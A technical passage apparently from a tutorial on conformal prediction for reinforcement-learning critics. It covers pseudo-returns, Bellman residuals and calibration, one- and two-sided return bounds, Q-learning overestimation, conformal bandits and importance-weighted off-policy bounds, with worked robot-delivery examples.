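5. Keep every possible return that lies in at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the B intervals.

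Random subsampling also weakens the dependence between neighbouring steps. The stricter miss rate αξ is needed because the intervals are merged. If each interval misses the return with probability αξ, the expected share of intervals that miss it is αξ, so by Markov's inequality this share reaches ξ with probability at most α.

### How far the tail can be trusted

Pseudo-returns are partly invented, so the usual rank argument covers pseudo-returns and leaves a gap to real ones. Gan and colleagues bound this gap. As the calibration set grows without limit, the coverage of the real return is at least 1 − α − Λ, where

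Λ = ½ E| ŵ − w | + √( 2Lγᵏ E[W] )

The first term is half the average error of the estimated weights ŵ relative to the true weights w. In the second term, L is an upper limit on the probability density of the return in any state, and W is the error of the distributional critic. W is the Wasserstein distance between the true and learned return distributions in the state where that distance is largest. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. E[W] is the average of W over training sets.

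Suppose L = 0.2, E[W] = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, and the weights are exact. With k = 1 the second term is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.40, so a nominal 90 per cent interval is guaranteed only 50 per cent coverage. With k = 5 the term falls to 0.256 and the guarantee rises to about 64 per cent. Each further step multiplies the term by √0.8, or about 0.89, and it first drops below 0.05 at k = 20.

The factor γᵏ arises because the first k rewards are real, so only the tail can be wrong, and discounting shrinks its error. The square root and the density limit L come from converting a distance between distributions into a difference in probability. If every return were 10 and the learned distribution put all its probability on 9.99, the distance would be 0.01, but an interval ending at 9.995 would contain all of the pseudo-returns and none of the real ones. The density limit rules out distributions this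 concentrated.

An engineer cannot calculate Λ from data because W depends on the unknown true distribution. The theorem describes how the error behaves as k changes, but it gives no guarantee for any particular interval or for a finite calibration set.

A small k can also make the calibration errors look too small, because the critic's mistake is on both sides of the comparison. Suppose the learned distribution is too high by the same amount c in every state. The prediction is then too high by c and the pseudo-return by γᵏc, so their difference contains only (1 − γᵏ)c of the bias. With γ = 0.8, this is 20 per cent of the bias at k = 1 and 67 per cent at k = 5. With γ = 0.99, it is 1 per cent and 5 per cent.

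### Tests of pseudo-returns

Gan and colleagues tested the method at a nominal coverage of 90 per cent. The simplest task has two states with average rewards of 2 and 1, and they used 400 trajectories of 30 steps with γ = 0.8. A second task has a continuous two-dimensional state and two actions, and they trained a neural critic for it on 200 trajectories. In both tasks, coverage was near 90 per cent for k from 1 to 5, with and without a change of policy. Intervals taken directly from the critic's learned quantiles covered too few returns. This comparison had the same result when they hid the two-state task's relevant state variable among 49 irrelevant ones.

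Larger k gave wider intervals. In the two-state task without a policy change, coverage was 0.87 at k = 1, 0.90 at k = 2 and 0.94 at k = 8, and the average interval length was 7.78, 8.24 and 9.50 respectively. The paper recommends k = 2 or 3.

That recommendation may depend on the merging rule. These figures use ξ = 0.8, so each single interval has a target coverage of 92 per cent, and the merged margin is larger than most of the single ones. With accurate pseudo-returns, coverage should therefore be at least 92 per cent, as it is in the test from k = 4 onwards. Coverage at k = 2 is slightly lower, at 0.90, probably because the critic's bias reduces it and the cautious merging rule offsets only part of the reduction. The choice of ξ also affects the results. At k = 2, ξ = 0.1 gave coverage of 0.95 and an average length of 10.21. In the main tests, ξ was selected using long simulated trajectories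 whose returns were nearly exact. Engineers would want pseudo-returns when they have only short recordings, but then they cannot select ξ this way.

The third task was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the flag, and γ was 0.99. The learned distribution, and so the baseline, came from a kernel density estimate (a smoothed histogram) of simulated returns, not from a distributional critic. Calibration again brought coverage close to 90 per cent, although results varied more between repetitions than in the other tasks. Returns in this task are discrete, so they have no density. Gan and colleagues call the density condition unnecessary for such returns, but their proof uses it, so the theorem does not cover the good empirical result in Mountain Car.

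### The one-step residual

The cheapest label needs one recorded step and no distributional model. The Bellman residual of a step is

δ_t = V̂(S_t) − [ R_t + γV̂(S_{t+1}) ]

which is the error against a one-step pseudo-return whose tail is the critic's own mean estimate. Every step in a dataset supplies one, including steps from trips that nobody recorded to the end. Calibrating on absolute residuals is legitimate, and given exchangeable steps the resulting margin covers the residual of a new step at the promised rate. The trouble starts when someone reads the margin as a bound on value error.

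In a task that gives a reward of 0.1 at every step forever, with γ = 0.99, every state has a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A critic that outputs 0 everywhere has a residual of −0.1 at every step, so every quantile of the absolute residuals is 0.1. Using that quantile as the margin around the critic's output gives an interval from −0.1 to 0.1. This interval always contains the one-step target, 0.1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.1, but never the value, which is 100 times the margin away from the critic's output.

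Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, trace this to cancellation. Write Δ(s) for the value error V̂(s) − V(s). The expected residual in state s, which they call the Bellman error, is then

ε(s) = Δ(s) − γ E[ Δ(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state. If neighbouring states have similar errors, the two terms nearly cancel, and a constant error c leaves only (1 − γ)c. They compare a critic that is 100 too high everywhere with one that is off by 1 in a random direction in each state. At γ = 0.99 both have an average absolute Bellman error of 1. Bootstrapped training tends to produce the first pattern, because it copies errors from one state to the states before it.

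Residuals do determine value errors if one adds them up. Along a complete trip the intermediate estimates cancel, and

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = V̂(S₀) − G

The discounted sum of the residuals is exactly the return error that a Monte Carlo label would have given. Taking expectations gives Δ(s) as the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors in all the states visited from s onwards. Since the discount factors add up to 1/(1 − γ), it follows that

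sup | V̂(s) − V(s) | ≤ sup | ε(s) | / (1 − γ)

where sup denotes the largest value over all states. The task that pays 0.1 per step attains this limit, as 0.1/0.01 = 10. Fujimoto and colleagues also give a lower limit, with 1 + γ in place of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a largest Bellman error of 1 is thus compatible with a largest value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

### Why a quantile cannot replace the largest error

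Putting a conformal quantile of the residuals on the right-hand side of this inequality and dividing by 1 − γ does not give a valid bound in general, because the value error in one state depends on the residuals in all the states that follow, including the few that the quantile leaves out. It would happen to work in the task above.

Suppose that γ = 0.99, every episode has 100 steps, and the critic overestimates the value of the last state by 100. Suppose also that training has propagated this error back until every earlier residual is zero. Only one step in a hundred then has a non-zero residual, so with a large calibration set the 95th percentile of the residuals is 0, and dividing it by 1 − γ = 0.01 gives a bound of 0. But the critic overestimates the value of every state, by 100 at the end of the episode and by about 37 at the start, so a bound meant to hold in 95 per cent of states fails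 in all of them.

The largest Bellman error would give a valid bound, but an engineer cannot compute it from a finite dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data lack even one state-action pair that the target policy can reach from the recorded ones, a value function can have zero Bellman error on all the data and an arbitrarily large value error. This happened in Zanger and colleagues' example of a chain of states, where the temporal differences on the recorded steps went to zero while the values stayed wrong.

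Using each trip's largest absolute residual as the score would fix the quantile. With probability at least 1 − α, no residual of a new trip would then exceed q̂ in absolute value, so the return would lie within q̂/(1 − γ) of the first prediction. But this requires complete trips, and calibrating directly on their returns gives a margin at least as tight.

A smaller difficulty is that residuals are noisy. Each recorded residual depends on one sampled reward and one sampled next state, so it equals the Bellman error only if the policy and the environment are deterministic. Otherwise, the expected squared residual is the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the one-step target, and a large residual may again be due only to chance.

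Fujimoto and colleagues removed this source of noise by using five deterministic simulated robots. They compared critics trained to minimise squared residuals directly with critics trained by fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly fits the estimates to targets from an older, frozen copy of the critic. On data from a noisy version of the target policy, the ranking by residual was usually the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. For the humanoid robot at the highest noise level, direct minimisation gave a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63 per cent of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation gave a Bellman error of 484 and a value error of 10 per cent. Even with a million steps from the target policy itself, the critics with the lowest Bellman error typically had the highest value error. The two errors correlated strongly on target-policy data among critics trained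 by the same method, so residuals remain a reasonable training signal there. But they are a poor basis for comparing critics, which also matters for conformal methods such as UNIQ, which builds its correction for offline learning from Bellman residuals.

### Correcting the average residual

Residuals can still reveal some systematic errors if one averages them over the right groups of states. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group states by the critic's own prediction. A critic is Bellman calibrated if

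V̂(S) = E[ R + γV̂(S′) | V̂(S) ]

with rewards and next states generated by the target policy. Among all states with a predicted value of 50, say, the average one-step target must also be 50. The word "calibration" here refers to agreement on average and has nothing to do with coverage.

The correction leaves the critic unchanged and adjusts its outputs. In the simplest version, the engineer sorts held-out states into bins by predicted value and replaces the prediction in each bin with the bin's average one-step target. The engineer then recomputes the targets with the new predictions and repeats the process. For the task that pays 0.1 per step, all states fall into one bin. The estimate rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.199, reaches 6.3 after 100 rounds and approaches the correct value of 10. Repetition matters because a single round removes only a hundredth of the error.

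What the method cannot do is separate states that the critic has lumped together. Suppose that the critic predicts 50 both for a customer who is always at home and for one who never is, and that the robot visits them equally often. The average target in the group is 50, so the critic is perfectly calibrated and wrong by 50 at each door. van der Laan and Kallus describe their criterion as "a minimal reliability requirement, not a guarantee of value accuracy". They prove that the root-mean-square value error is at most

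( √C / (1 − γ) ) × ( calibration error + refinement error )

The refinement error is what would remain after the best possible relabelling, 50 in this example. C measures how far the distribution of states drifts as the policy runs, and equals 1 without drift. Binning drives the calibration error towards zero as data accumulate, provided that the weights for the change of policy are accurate. It doesn't require the critic's model class to contain the true value function. The refinement error remains, and nobody can measure it without knowing the true values. The inequality also applies to an average over states, so it gives no interval for any single state.

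The gains in their tests varied with the kind of mistake. In synthetic tasks where training had stopped too early, relabelling reduced the mean squared value error by about 20 per cent. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they froze a neural critic and relabelled its outputs for eleven target policies. The calibration error fell by about 22 per cent, while the mean squared Bellman error hardly changed.

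Relabelling can still be useful before conformal calibration, because removing a shared bias often makes the margin smaller. If the engineer fits the new labels on data separate from the calibration set, the corrected critic is a fixed predictor, and its errors against complete returns give a valid margin. The coverage comes entirely from these measured returns.

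## One-sided and two-sided bounds

The absolute errors used so far do not show whether an estimate was too high or too low, but for many decisions only one direction matters. If a robot uses the critic's predicted return to decide whether to set out, an overestimate can make it set out when it should not, while an underestimate at worst makes it miss an opportunity. If the nonconformity score keeps its sign, the engineer can bound the return from below, from above, or from both sides with a separate margin for each.

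### Keeping the sign

For a lower bound, the score is the signed error itself:

s(x, G) = V̂(x) − G

The margin q̂ is again the calibration score of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The new return is at least V̂(x) − q̂ exactly when the new score is at most q̂, so the rank argument gives

P( G ≥ V̂(X) − q̂ ) ≥ 1 − α

With the 19 delivery errors and α = 0.2, the 16th smallest signed error is 7, so the lower bound is the estimate minus 7. The symmetric interval has the same lower end. A signed error is never larger than its absolute value, so at the same α the one-sided bound can't be looser than the symmetric interval's lower end. Here the two are equal because the large errors are all overestimates, and their ranks are the same with or without the sign.

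When errors fall on both sides, a one-sided bound needs a smaller margin than a two-sided interval. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a 90 per cent interval needs a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, while a 90 per cent lower bound needs only 1.28. The interval allows 5 per cent of true values to fall above it and 5 per cent below, whereas the lower bound allows all 10 per cent to fall below. The difference shrinks as α does, and at 99 per cent the two margins are 2.58 and 2.33.

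An upper bound uses errors with the opposite sign, G − V̂(x), and adds their quantile to the estimate. The 19 reversed errors range from −12 to 2, and the 16th smallest is −1, so the upper bound is the estimate minus 1. A bound below the estimate is correct for this critic because the return fell at least 1 short of the prediction on 16 of the 19 trips.

### A separate margin for each tail

Together, these two bounds give an interval from the estimate minus 7 to the estimate minus 1, but its guaranteed coverage is only 60 per cent. Each end fails with probability up to 0.2, so by the union bound, the probability that at least one end fails is at most the sum, 0.4. To keep this sum at α, the engineer computes each end at α/2.

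With 19 errors, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18 on each side. The 18th smallest signed error is 9 and the 18th smallest reversed error is 1, so the interval runs from the estimate minus 9 to the estimate plus 1. For a predicted return of 30, the four kinds of bound compare as follows.

| Bound at α = 0.2 | Result | Lower end holds with probability at least | Upper end holds with probability at least |
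|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | 23 or more | 0.8 | no upper end |
| Upper bound only | 29 or less | no lower end | 0.8 |
| Symmetric interval | 23 to 37 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Separate tails | 21 to 31 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Calibrating the two tails separately shortens the interval from 14 to 10, because the interval no longer has to be centred on a biased estimate. However, the lower end drops from 23 to 21. Someone who will act only on the lower end should therefore use a one-sided bound, which allocates none of the allowed error probability to the upper end. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) also calibrates the tails separately, to move the interval when the policy changes.

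*Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) proves that an interval with α/2 in each tail has coverage between 1 − α and about 1 − α/2, and describes the gap as a possible loss of efficiency. The loss is usually much smaller than this gap. If the ends are in the right order, a return cannot lie both below the lower end and above the upper end, so the interval's miss rate is exactly the sum of the two tail miss rates. If there are also no ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 2/(n + 1).

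An interval with separate tails needs more data than a one-sided bound. It is finite only if n ≥ 2/α − 1, so at α = 0.1 it needs 19 cases, while a one-sided bound needs 9. The difference matters most when the engineer also calibrates by group. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) recommends combining separate tails with calibration by group for highly skewed scores. The five wet-floor trips are enough for a finite lower bound at α = 0.2, the estimate minus 12, but an interval with separate tails would need nine trips.

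Calibrating the two tails separately does not always shorten the interval. On eleven standard datasets, *Conformalized Quantile Regression* reports an average length of 1.40 for its neural-network intervals with one shared margin and 1.58 with separate margins, at about the same coverage. Cuonzo and Deliu found a similar increase in simulations of outcomes with a long lower tail. Their 90 per cent intervals had an average width of 2.29 when built from absolute errors and 2.63 with separate tails. The absolute-error intervals were narrower because nearly all their misses were on one side: outcomes fell below the lower end 9.5 per cent of the time and almost never rose above the upper end. In the robot example, separate tails shorten the interval by shifting it to correct for an off-centre critic. The forecast in the simulation was already roughly centred, and limiting the misses below to 5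 per cent required extending the interval far into the long tail.

The lower end of an ordinary 90 per cent interval is therefore not a 95 per cent lower bound. That end alone is guaranteed to hold only 90 per cent of the time, and in this simulation it held 90.5 per cent of the time. Cuonzo and Deliu found the same problem in real data when they forecast daily returns of three exchange-traded funds, aiming for 10 per cent of returns to fall below the lower end. With two-sided 80 per cent intervals, more than 10 per cent fell below it in all three funds, while separately calibrated lower bounds came closest to the target.

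The split need not be equal. With 0.15 below and 0.05 above, the 19 errors give an interval from the estimate minus 8 to the estimate plus 2, which again has length 10 but a higher lower end. A one-sided lower bound is the extreme case, with all of α assigned below. *Conformal Prediction for Regression Models with Asymmetrically Distributed Errors* (2024) presents a way to learn the split that gives the shortest interval, applied to aircraft navigation during landing. To keep the guarantee, the engineer must choose the split before looking at the calibration errors, or choose it using separate data.

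### Why maximising produces overestimates

The robot critic tends to overestimate, and a critic trained by Q-learning is likely to do so. Suppose that three routes all have a true value of 50 and that each estimate has independent normal noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 58.5. An agent that takes the route with the highest estimate still gets 50.

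The reason takes one line. Let a* be the action that is truly best. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for a*, whatever the noise, so

E[ maxₐ Q̂(s,a) ] ≥ E[ Q̂(s,a*) ] = maxₐ Q(s,a)

The two sides are equal only if a* always has the highest estimate. If the routes were worth 50, 10 and 10, noise of this size would hardly ever change which one had the highest estimate, and the bias would almost vanish. The bias is therefore largest when actions have similar values. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where the chosen option should be expected to be worth less than its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased.

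*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which credits the basic result to Thrun and Schwartz (1993), notes that bootstrapping compounds the bias. If every state offered three equally good actions with the noise above, and γ were 0.9, the bias b of each estimate would settle at about 76, the solution of b = 0.9(b + 8.46). Real training averages out some of the noise, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the bias in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that learning errors alone, without random rewards, can make Q-learning too optimistic in large deterministic problems. It also reports that overestimates in Atari games were more common and severe than previously thought.

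The survey reports that Double DQN, the deep version of double Q-learning, cut overestimation on 49 Atari games by a factor of three to five. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, attribute the remaining overestimation to Double DQN training only one value function directly, which leaves its two estimators correlated. Training two value functions directly reduced overestimation further across 57 games.

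Other remedies overcorrect for overestimation. Clipped double Q-learning, for example, builds its target from the smaller of two estimates. If both estimates of an action have the noise described above and are independent, the smaller one is 5.6 too low on average. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that TD3, a widely used algorithm with this target, can underestimate values. Training with a maximum therefore doesn't determine the direction of a critic's bias, so an engineer has to measure it.

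### Clipped scores

If the critic's predictions are usually too low, the quantile of the signed errors can be negative. If each of the robot critic's predictions were 10 lower, the errors would run from −12 to 2, and the 16th smallest would be −3. Subtracting −3 raises the estimate, so a trip with a prediction of 20 would get a lower bound of 23. The original critic predicted 30 for that trip and gave the same bound, because signed scores cancel any constant shift in the predictions.

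Some methods forbid this upward correction by using the clipped score

s(x, G) = max( 0, V̂(x) − G )

which counts every underestimate as an error of zero. Clipping doesn't change the order of the positive errors, so the margin is the same as the signed one whenever that is positive, and zero otherwise. (The clipped score is unrelated to clipped double Q-learning.) For the lowered critic the clipped bound is 20 instead of 23. It is still valid but holds on 18 of the 19 calibration trips, far more often than the required 80 per cent. Tabbara and colleagues use this score for a learned safety value, where a bound above zero lets the robot's main controller keep its action.

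Clipping is reasonable because raising an estimate relies on the calibration trips being typical of later ones. With a clipped score, calibration can make the agent more cautious than its critic but not less. However, the bound is loose when the critic's estimates are already conservative. In Cuonzo and Deliu's skewed simulation, the predicted upper quantile was too high, and clipping prevented calibration from lowering it. The upper bound then held 100 per cent of the time, against a target of 95 per cent, and the intervals averaged 3.36 in width, compared with 2.74 for signed scores. If the exchangeability assumption is credible, signed scores are the better default.

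### Matching the bound to the decision

A lower bound suits decisions about whether to accept an action. If a delivery is worth making only when it returns at least 15, the robot can go whenever the lower bound is 15 or more. It will then accept a delivery that returns less than 15 only if the bound fails, which happens on at most a fraction α of all trips, though the fraction among accepted trips may be higher. *Learning Pareto-Efficient Decisions with Confidence* (2021) therefore gives only lower bounds on the rewards of each decision.

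Costs need an upper bound, because the dangerous error is predicting too low a cost. Suppose a second critic predicts that a trip will use 40 units of charge, and the battery holds 50. The engineer needs the upper quantile of realised minus predicted use, and the robot should go only if that quantile is at most 10. Applying the lower-bound recipe to a cost critic without changing the sign would guard against trips that use less charge than predicted, which are harmless.

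Some decisions need both a lower and an upper bound. A lower bound of 10 fails the delivery threshold of 15, but does not show that the trip would be bad. If the upper bound is 12, the robot can reject the trip with some confidence. If it is 40, the calibration errors are too large to tell whether the trip would meet the threshold, and it may be worth collecting more data there or training the critic further. More data will help only if the interval is wide because of the critic's errors rather than chance.

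Whether to use α or α/2 depends on whether both bounds must hold at once. To limit wrong acceptances and wrong rejections to α each, the engineer can compute both bounds at α. An interval meant to contain the return with probability 1 − α needs α/2 for each bound, because it is wrong if either bound fails. The two rates can also differ if one kind of miss is more harmful. Cuonzo and Deliu give the example of patients with high blood pressure after surgery, for whom a spike is more dangerous than a drop. Allowing 2 per cent of outcomes to fall above the interval and 8 per cent below it keeps the total miss rate at 10 per cent, but a finite upper bound then requires at least 49 calibration cases.

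### Upper bounds for exploration

An agent that can gather its own data has a second use for upper bounds. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. UCB1, a standard algorithm, picks the arm with the highest value of

μ̂ + c √( 2 ln t / N )

where μ̂ is the arm's average reward so far, N the number of times the agent has picked it, t the number of rounds and c the range of the rewards. An arm can have a high upper bound because it is good or because the agent has rarely tried it. In the first case picking it pays, and in the second the new observation shrinks the bonus and corrects the mistake. Algorithms of this kind are called optimistic.

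Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Bandits*, replace the bonus with a conformal interval for each arm's next reward and pick the arm with the highest upper end. This interval adapts to the spread of the rewards, while UCB1 uses only their range. They simulated three arms whose rewards had a scale of 0.01, with a gap of 0.01 between the best mean and the others, and set c to 0.1. At round 2,000, UCB1's bonus for an arm would still exceed that gap unless the agent had tried the arm about 1,500 times. The conformal rule picked the best arm more often and lost less reward, whether the rewards were normal, heavy-tailed or skewed.

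Rules that used the midpoint of the interval, or even only its lower end, also beat UCB1, and the midpoint did best, so optimism does not explain this advantage. A more likely explanation is that UCB1's bonus was far too large for rewards with so little spread.

The conformal rule also has a weakness that these simulations were unlikely to expose. Its upper bound is for the next reward, so it does not converge to the mean as data accumulate. Suppose one arm always pays 9 and another pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. A 90 per cent upper bound for the second arm stays at 10 however often the agent tries it, so the agent keeps choosing that arm and loses 4 per round on average. UCB1 bounds the mean, and its bound for that arm falls towards 5. In the simulations with normal and heavy-tailed rewards, all arms had the same spread, and the arm with the highest mean also had the highest upper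 quantile.

In Cuonzo and Deliu's comparison, the conformal intervals contained about 80 per cent of the best arm's rewards, as intended, while UCB1's contained 78 per cent in the heavy-tailed case and 71 per cent with a larger gap. But UCB1's bounds are meant to contain the mean reward, so these figures do not show that they failed. The conformal guarantee is less secure here than with a fixed calibration set, because the agent's past rewards influence which arms it samples. Cuonzo and Deliu therefore adjust α according to whether each new reward falls inside its interval.

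A further test applied the rules to daily choices between three portfolio strategies from 2018 to 2025, ignoring trading costs. Always using the upper bound gave a total return of 62 per cent, against 22 per cent for UCB1 and 68 per cent for holding all the funds in equal shares. A version that switched to lower bounds whenever a separate model classified the market as in a downturn returned 154 per cent. Matching the side of the bound to market conditions seems to have helped, but much of the gain probably came from the market signal, which also raised the return of a UCB1 variant from 34 to 104 per cent.

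### Valid but useless bounds

Minus infinity is a valid lower bound on any return, but it doesn't help with decisions, so coverage alone does not show that a bound is useful. Cuonzo and Deliu advise judging intervals by width and coverage together. A one-sided bound has no width, so the engineer needs another measure of tightness, such as the average distance from the bound to the observed return.

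The training loss for quantile models combines both requirements. For a lower bound at α = 0.2, each unit of distance between the return and the bound adds 0.2 to the loss if the return is above the bound and 0.8 if it is below. If 19 new trips had the same errors as the calibration trips, the bound with a margin of 7 would have an average loss of 1.0. The estimate with no margin would average 3.3 because returns so often fall below it. A margin of 20 would average 3.2 because the bound would be lower than necessary, even though no return would fall below it.

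For an agent that accepts or rejects actions, a more direct check is to count how many good actions it rejects. If 60 of 100 recorded deliveries returned at least 15 and the lower bound would have allowed only 6 of those 60, the robot would have rejected nine in ten good deliveries.

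## Bounds for a policy that did not collect the data

The bounds so far need calibration cases that resemble the new case. If another policy collected the data, it took actions in different proportions, so the recorded returns have a different distribution from those the target policy will produce. Importance weights can restore the guarantee if they are accurate. This works well for a single decision, but over many steps the weights become so uneven that almost all of the data have little effect on the bound.

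### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, solved a simpler problem, in which only the mix of states changes. They give each state x a weight w(x), which is how much more likely x is among new cases than among calibration cases. For a new case in state x, calibration score i gets the share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / ( w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x) )

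and the new case gets the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum. Nobody knows the new case's score yet, so the method places its share at infinity. The margin is the smallest score at which the shares of all scores up to and including it add up to at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal margin. Only the ratios between weights matter, because any common factor cancels.

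The proof differs from the rank argument in one step. Suppose we see all n + 1 cases without knowing which is new. Each is equally likely to be the new one if there is no shift, but under a shift the probability that case i is new is proportional to its weight. The new score therefore falls at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

The 19 delivery trips used earlier included five on wet floors, with signed errors of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12, and fourteen on dry floors, with errors between −2 and 6. If the rainy season triples the odds of a wet floor, each wet trip has weight 3 and each dry trip weight 1, for a total of 29. A new trip on a dry floor adds 1, which brings the total to 30, so at α = 0.2 the errors up to the margin need a combined weight of at least 24. Errors up to 8 have a combined weight of 23 and errors up to 9 have 26, so the margin for a lower bound is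 9. The unweighted margin was 7, which covers only 20/29 of the calibration weight, or 69 per cent.

Weighting leaves the engineer with less data than the number of trips suggests. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size,

n_eff = ( Σ wᵢ )² / Σ wᵢ²

which gives about 14 for these 19 trips. In their 2019 test, they predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections from 1,503 measurements, with a target of 90 per cent. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals covered 90.2 per cent of outcomes when nothing changed and 82.2 per cent after a shift in the inputs. Weighting with the true ratios raised coverage to 90.8 per cent, but it varied more from split to split, as one would expect from a smaller effective sample.

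The margin is infinite whenever the new case's own share exceeds α, because the shares of the finite scores then add up to less than 1 − α. In the robot example at α = 0.1, this happens on wet floors once each wet trip weighs more than 3.5 times as much as a dry one, while the margin on dry floors stays finite. The engineer can therefore use infinite margins to identify the states where the calibration data are too thin for a bound at the chosen level.

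### Weights for a single decision

A change of policy leaves the mix of starting states alone and changes what follows from each of them. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, extend the weighted method to one-step decisions of this kind. Their weight depends on the outcome as well as the state:

w(x, y) = P(y | x, target policy) / P(y | x, behaviour policy)

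At the junction from the first example, route A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise, and route B always returns 9. Suppose the behaviour policy takes each route half the time and the target policy takes route A nine times in ten. A return of 10 then has probability 0.81 under the target policy and 0.45 under the behaviour policy, so its weight is 1.8. A return of 1 also has weight 1.8, and a return of 9 has weight 0.2.

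The new case's weight now depends on its unknown outcome, so the engineer has to try many candidate outcomes, compute the margin for each, and keep each one whose score is within its margin. Taufiq and colleagues used a grid of 100 values.

The weights usually have to come from estimates of the behaviour policy and of the outcome distribution for each action. If ŵ is the estimated weight, scaled to average 1 on the behaviour policy's data, coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where

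Δ = ½ E| ŵ(X, Y) − w(X, Y) |

The reason is that incorrect weights are still correct for some other distribution, and the intervals have their full coverage under that distribution. Δ is the most that the probability of any event can differ between that distribution and the true one. Suppose the engineer at the junction believes that the behaviour policy took route A 60 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50. The scaled weights are then 1.71 and 0.29 instead of 1.8 and 0.2, Δ is 0.043, and a nominal 90 per cent interval has guaranteed coverage of only 85.7 per cent. In practice nobody can compute Δ, because it depends on the true weights, which are unknown.

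Taufiq and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on simulated decisions with four actions, 5,000 calibration cases and a 90 per cent target. The results below are for the largest change of policy they tried in this simulation.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the change of policy | 0.85 | 9.00 |
| Sample outcomes from the fitted outcome model | 0.87 | 8.33 |
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 0.91 | 9.97 |
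| Weighted conformal, true weights | 0.90 | 9.59 |
| Union of separate intervals for each action | 0.96 | 11.4 |
| Quantiles of the reweighted outcomes, the same for every state | 0.94 | 43.12 |

The second and third rows use the same outcome model, but coverage was better when the model was used only for the weights than when it was used for the interval itself. In a further test on web-search records, ignoring the change of policy raised coverage from 0.91 to 0.96, while the weighted sets stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. Unweighted bounds can therefore also be too cautious, and the calibration errors alone don't show whether the bounds are too wide or too narrow.

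### Discarding cases instead of modelling outcomes

An outcome model is hard to fit when states are complex. In *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) avoid fitting one by selecting recorded cases that look as if the target policy had produced them.

Keeping a recorded case only when its action matches one drawn from the target policy generally selects the wrong mix of cases. Suppose the behaviour policy takes route A 80 per cent of the time and route B otherwise, while the target policy takes each route half the time. The kept cases through route A make up 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of all recorded cases, and those through route B make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent. Route A therefore accounts for 80 per cent of the kept cases instead of 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule is correct only if the target policy is deterministic or the behaviour policy chooses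 uniformly at random.

They draw the matching action from a pseudo-policy instead, with probabilities proportional to the target probability divided by the behaviour probability. The ratios here are 0.625 for route A and 2.5 for route B, so the pseudo-policy picks route A with probability 0.2 and route B with probability 0.8. Matching then keeps 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of cases through route A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent through route B, giving the required even split.

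The fraction of cases kept, 32 per cent in this example, can vary from state to state. When it does, the mix of states among the kept cases shifts, and ordinary weighting corrects the shift. If the behaviour probabilities are known, as in a randomised experiment, coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size and any outcome distribution. If the engineer has to estimate them, the paper proves coverage only in the limit of large samples.

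Two variants waste less data. One keeps every calibration case and multiplies its weight by the probability that the pseudo-policy would have kept it, so the weight becomes the ratio of target to behaviour probability for the recorded action. The other repeats the random selection many times and merges the intervals. The theorem for merging requires each interval to use a stricter miss rate, which is α/2 at the setting used in the experiments, but the experiments used α to get shorter intervals. Coverage was still close to the target, though no theorem guarantees this when each interval uses α.

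Zhang and colleagues also applied the methods to an experiment on a short-video platform with two million daily users, in which a pop-up encouraged some users to try the search function. The platform's behaviour policy was known, and search frequencies were very heavy-tailed. The four versions of the method covered between 89.6 and 91.0 per cent of outcomes, against a target of 90 per cent.

All of these guarantees are averages over calibration sets. Wan and colleagues obtain the stronger PAC guarantee by rejection sampling. Let B be the largest ratio of target to behaviour probability for any state and action. The method keeps each case with probability equal to its ratio divided by B. In the example B is 2.5, so the method keeps a quarter of the route A cases and all of the route B cases, and each route's kept cases make up 20 per cent of the original data. The kept cases are independent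 draws from the distribution that the target policy would produce, states included, so the exact binomial calculation applies to them unchanged.

About 40 of 100 calibration cases would remain. With 40 cases, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the margin is the 36th smallest score. If coverage had to hold only on average, the margin would be the 33rd smallest score.

Rejection sampling also works for continuous actions such as drug doses, where a pseudo-policy has almost no chance of matching the recorded action exactly. But B is a maximum over all states, so one state with a ratio of 50 would cut the kept data to 2 per cent in every state. If the behaviour policy has to be estimated, the allowed miss rate rises by Δ, where ŵ is now the estimated ratio for the recorded action.

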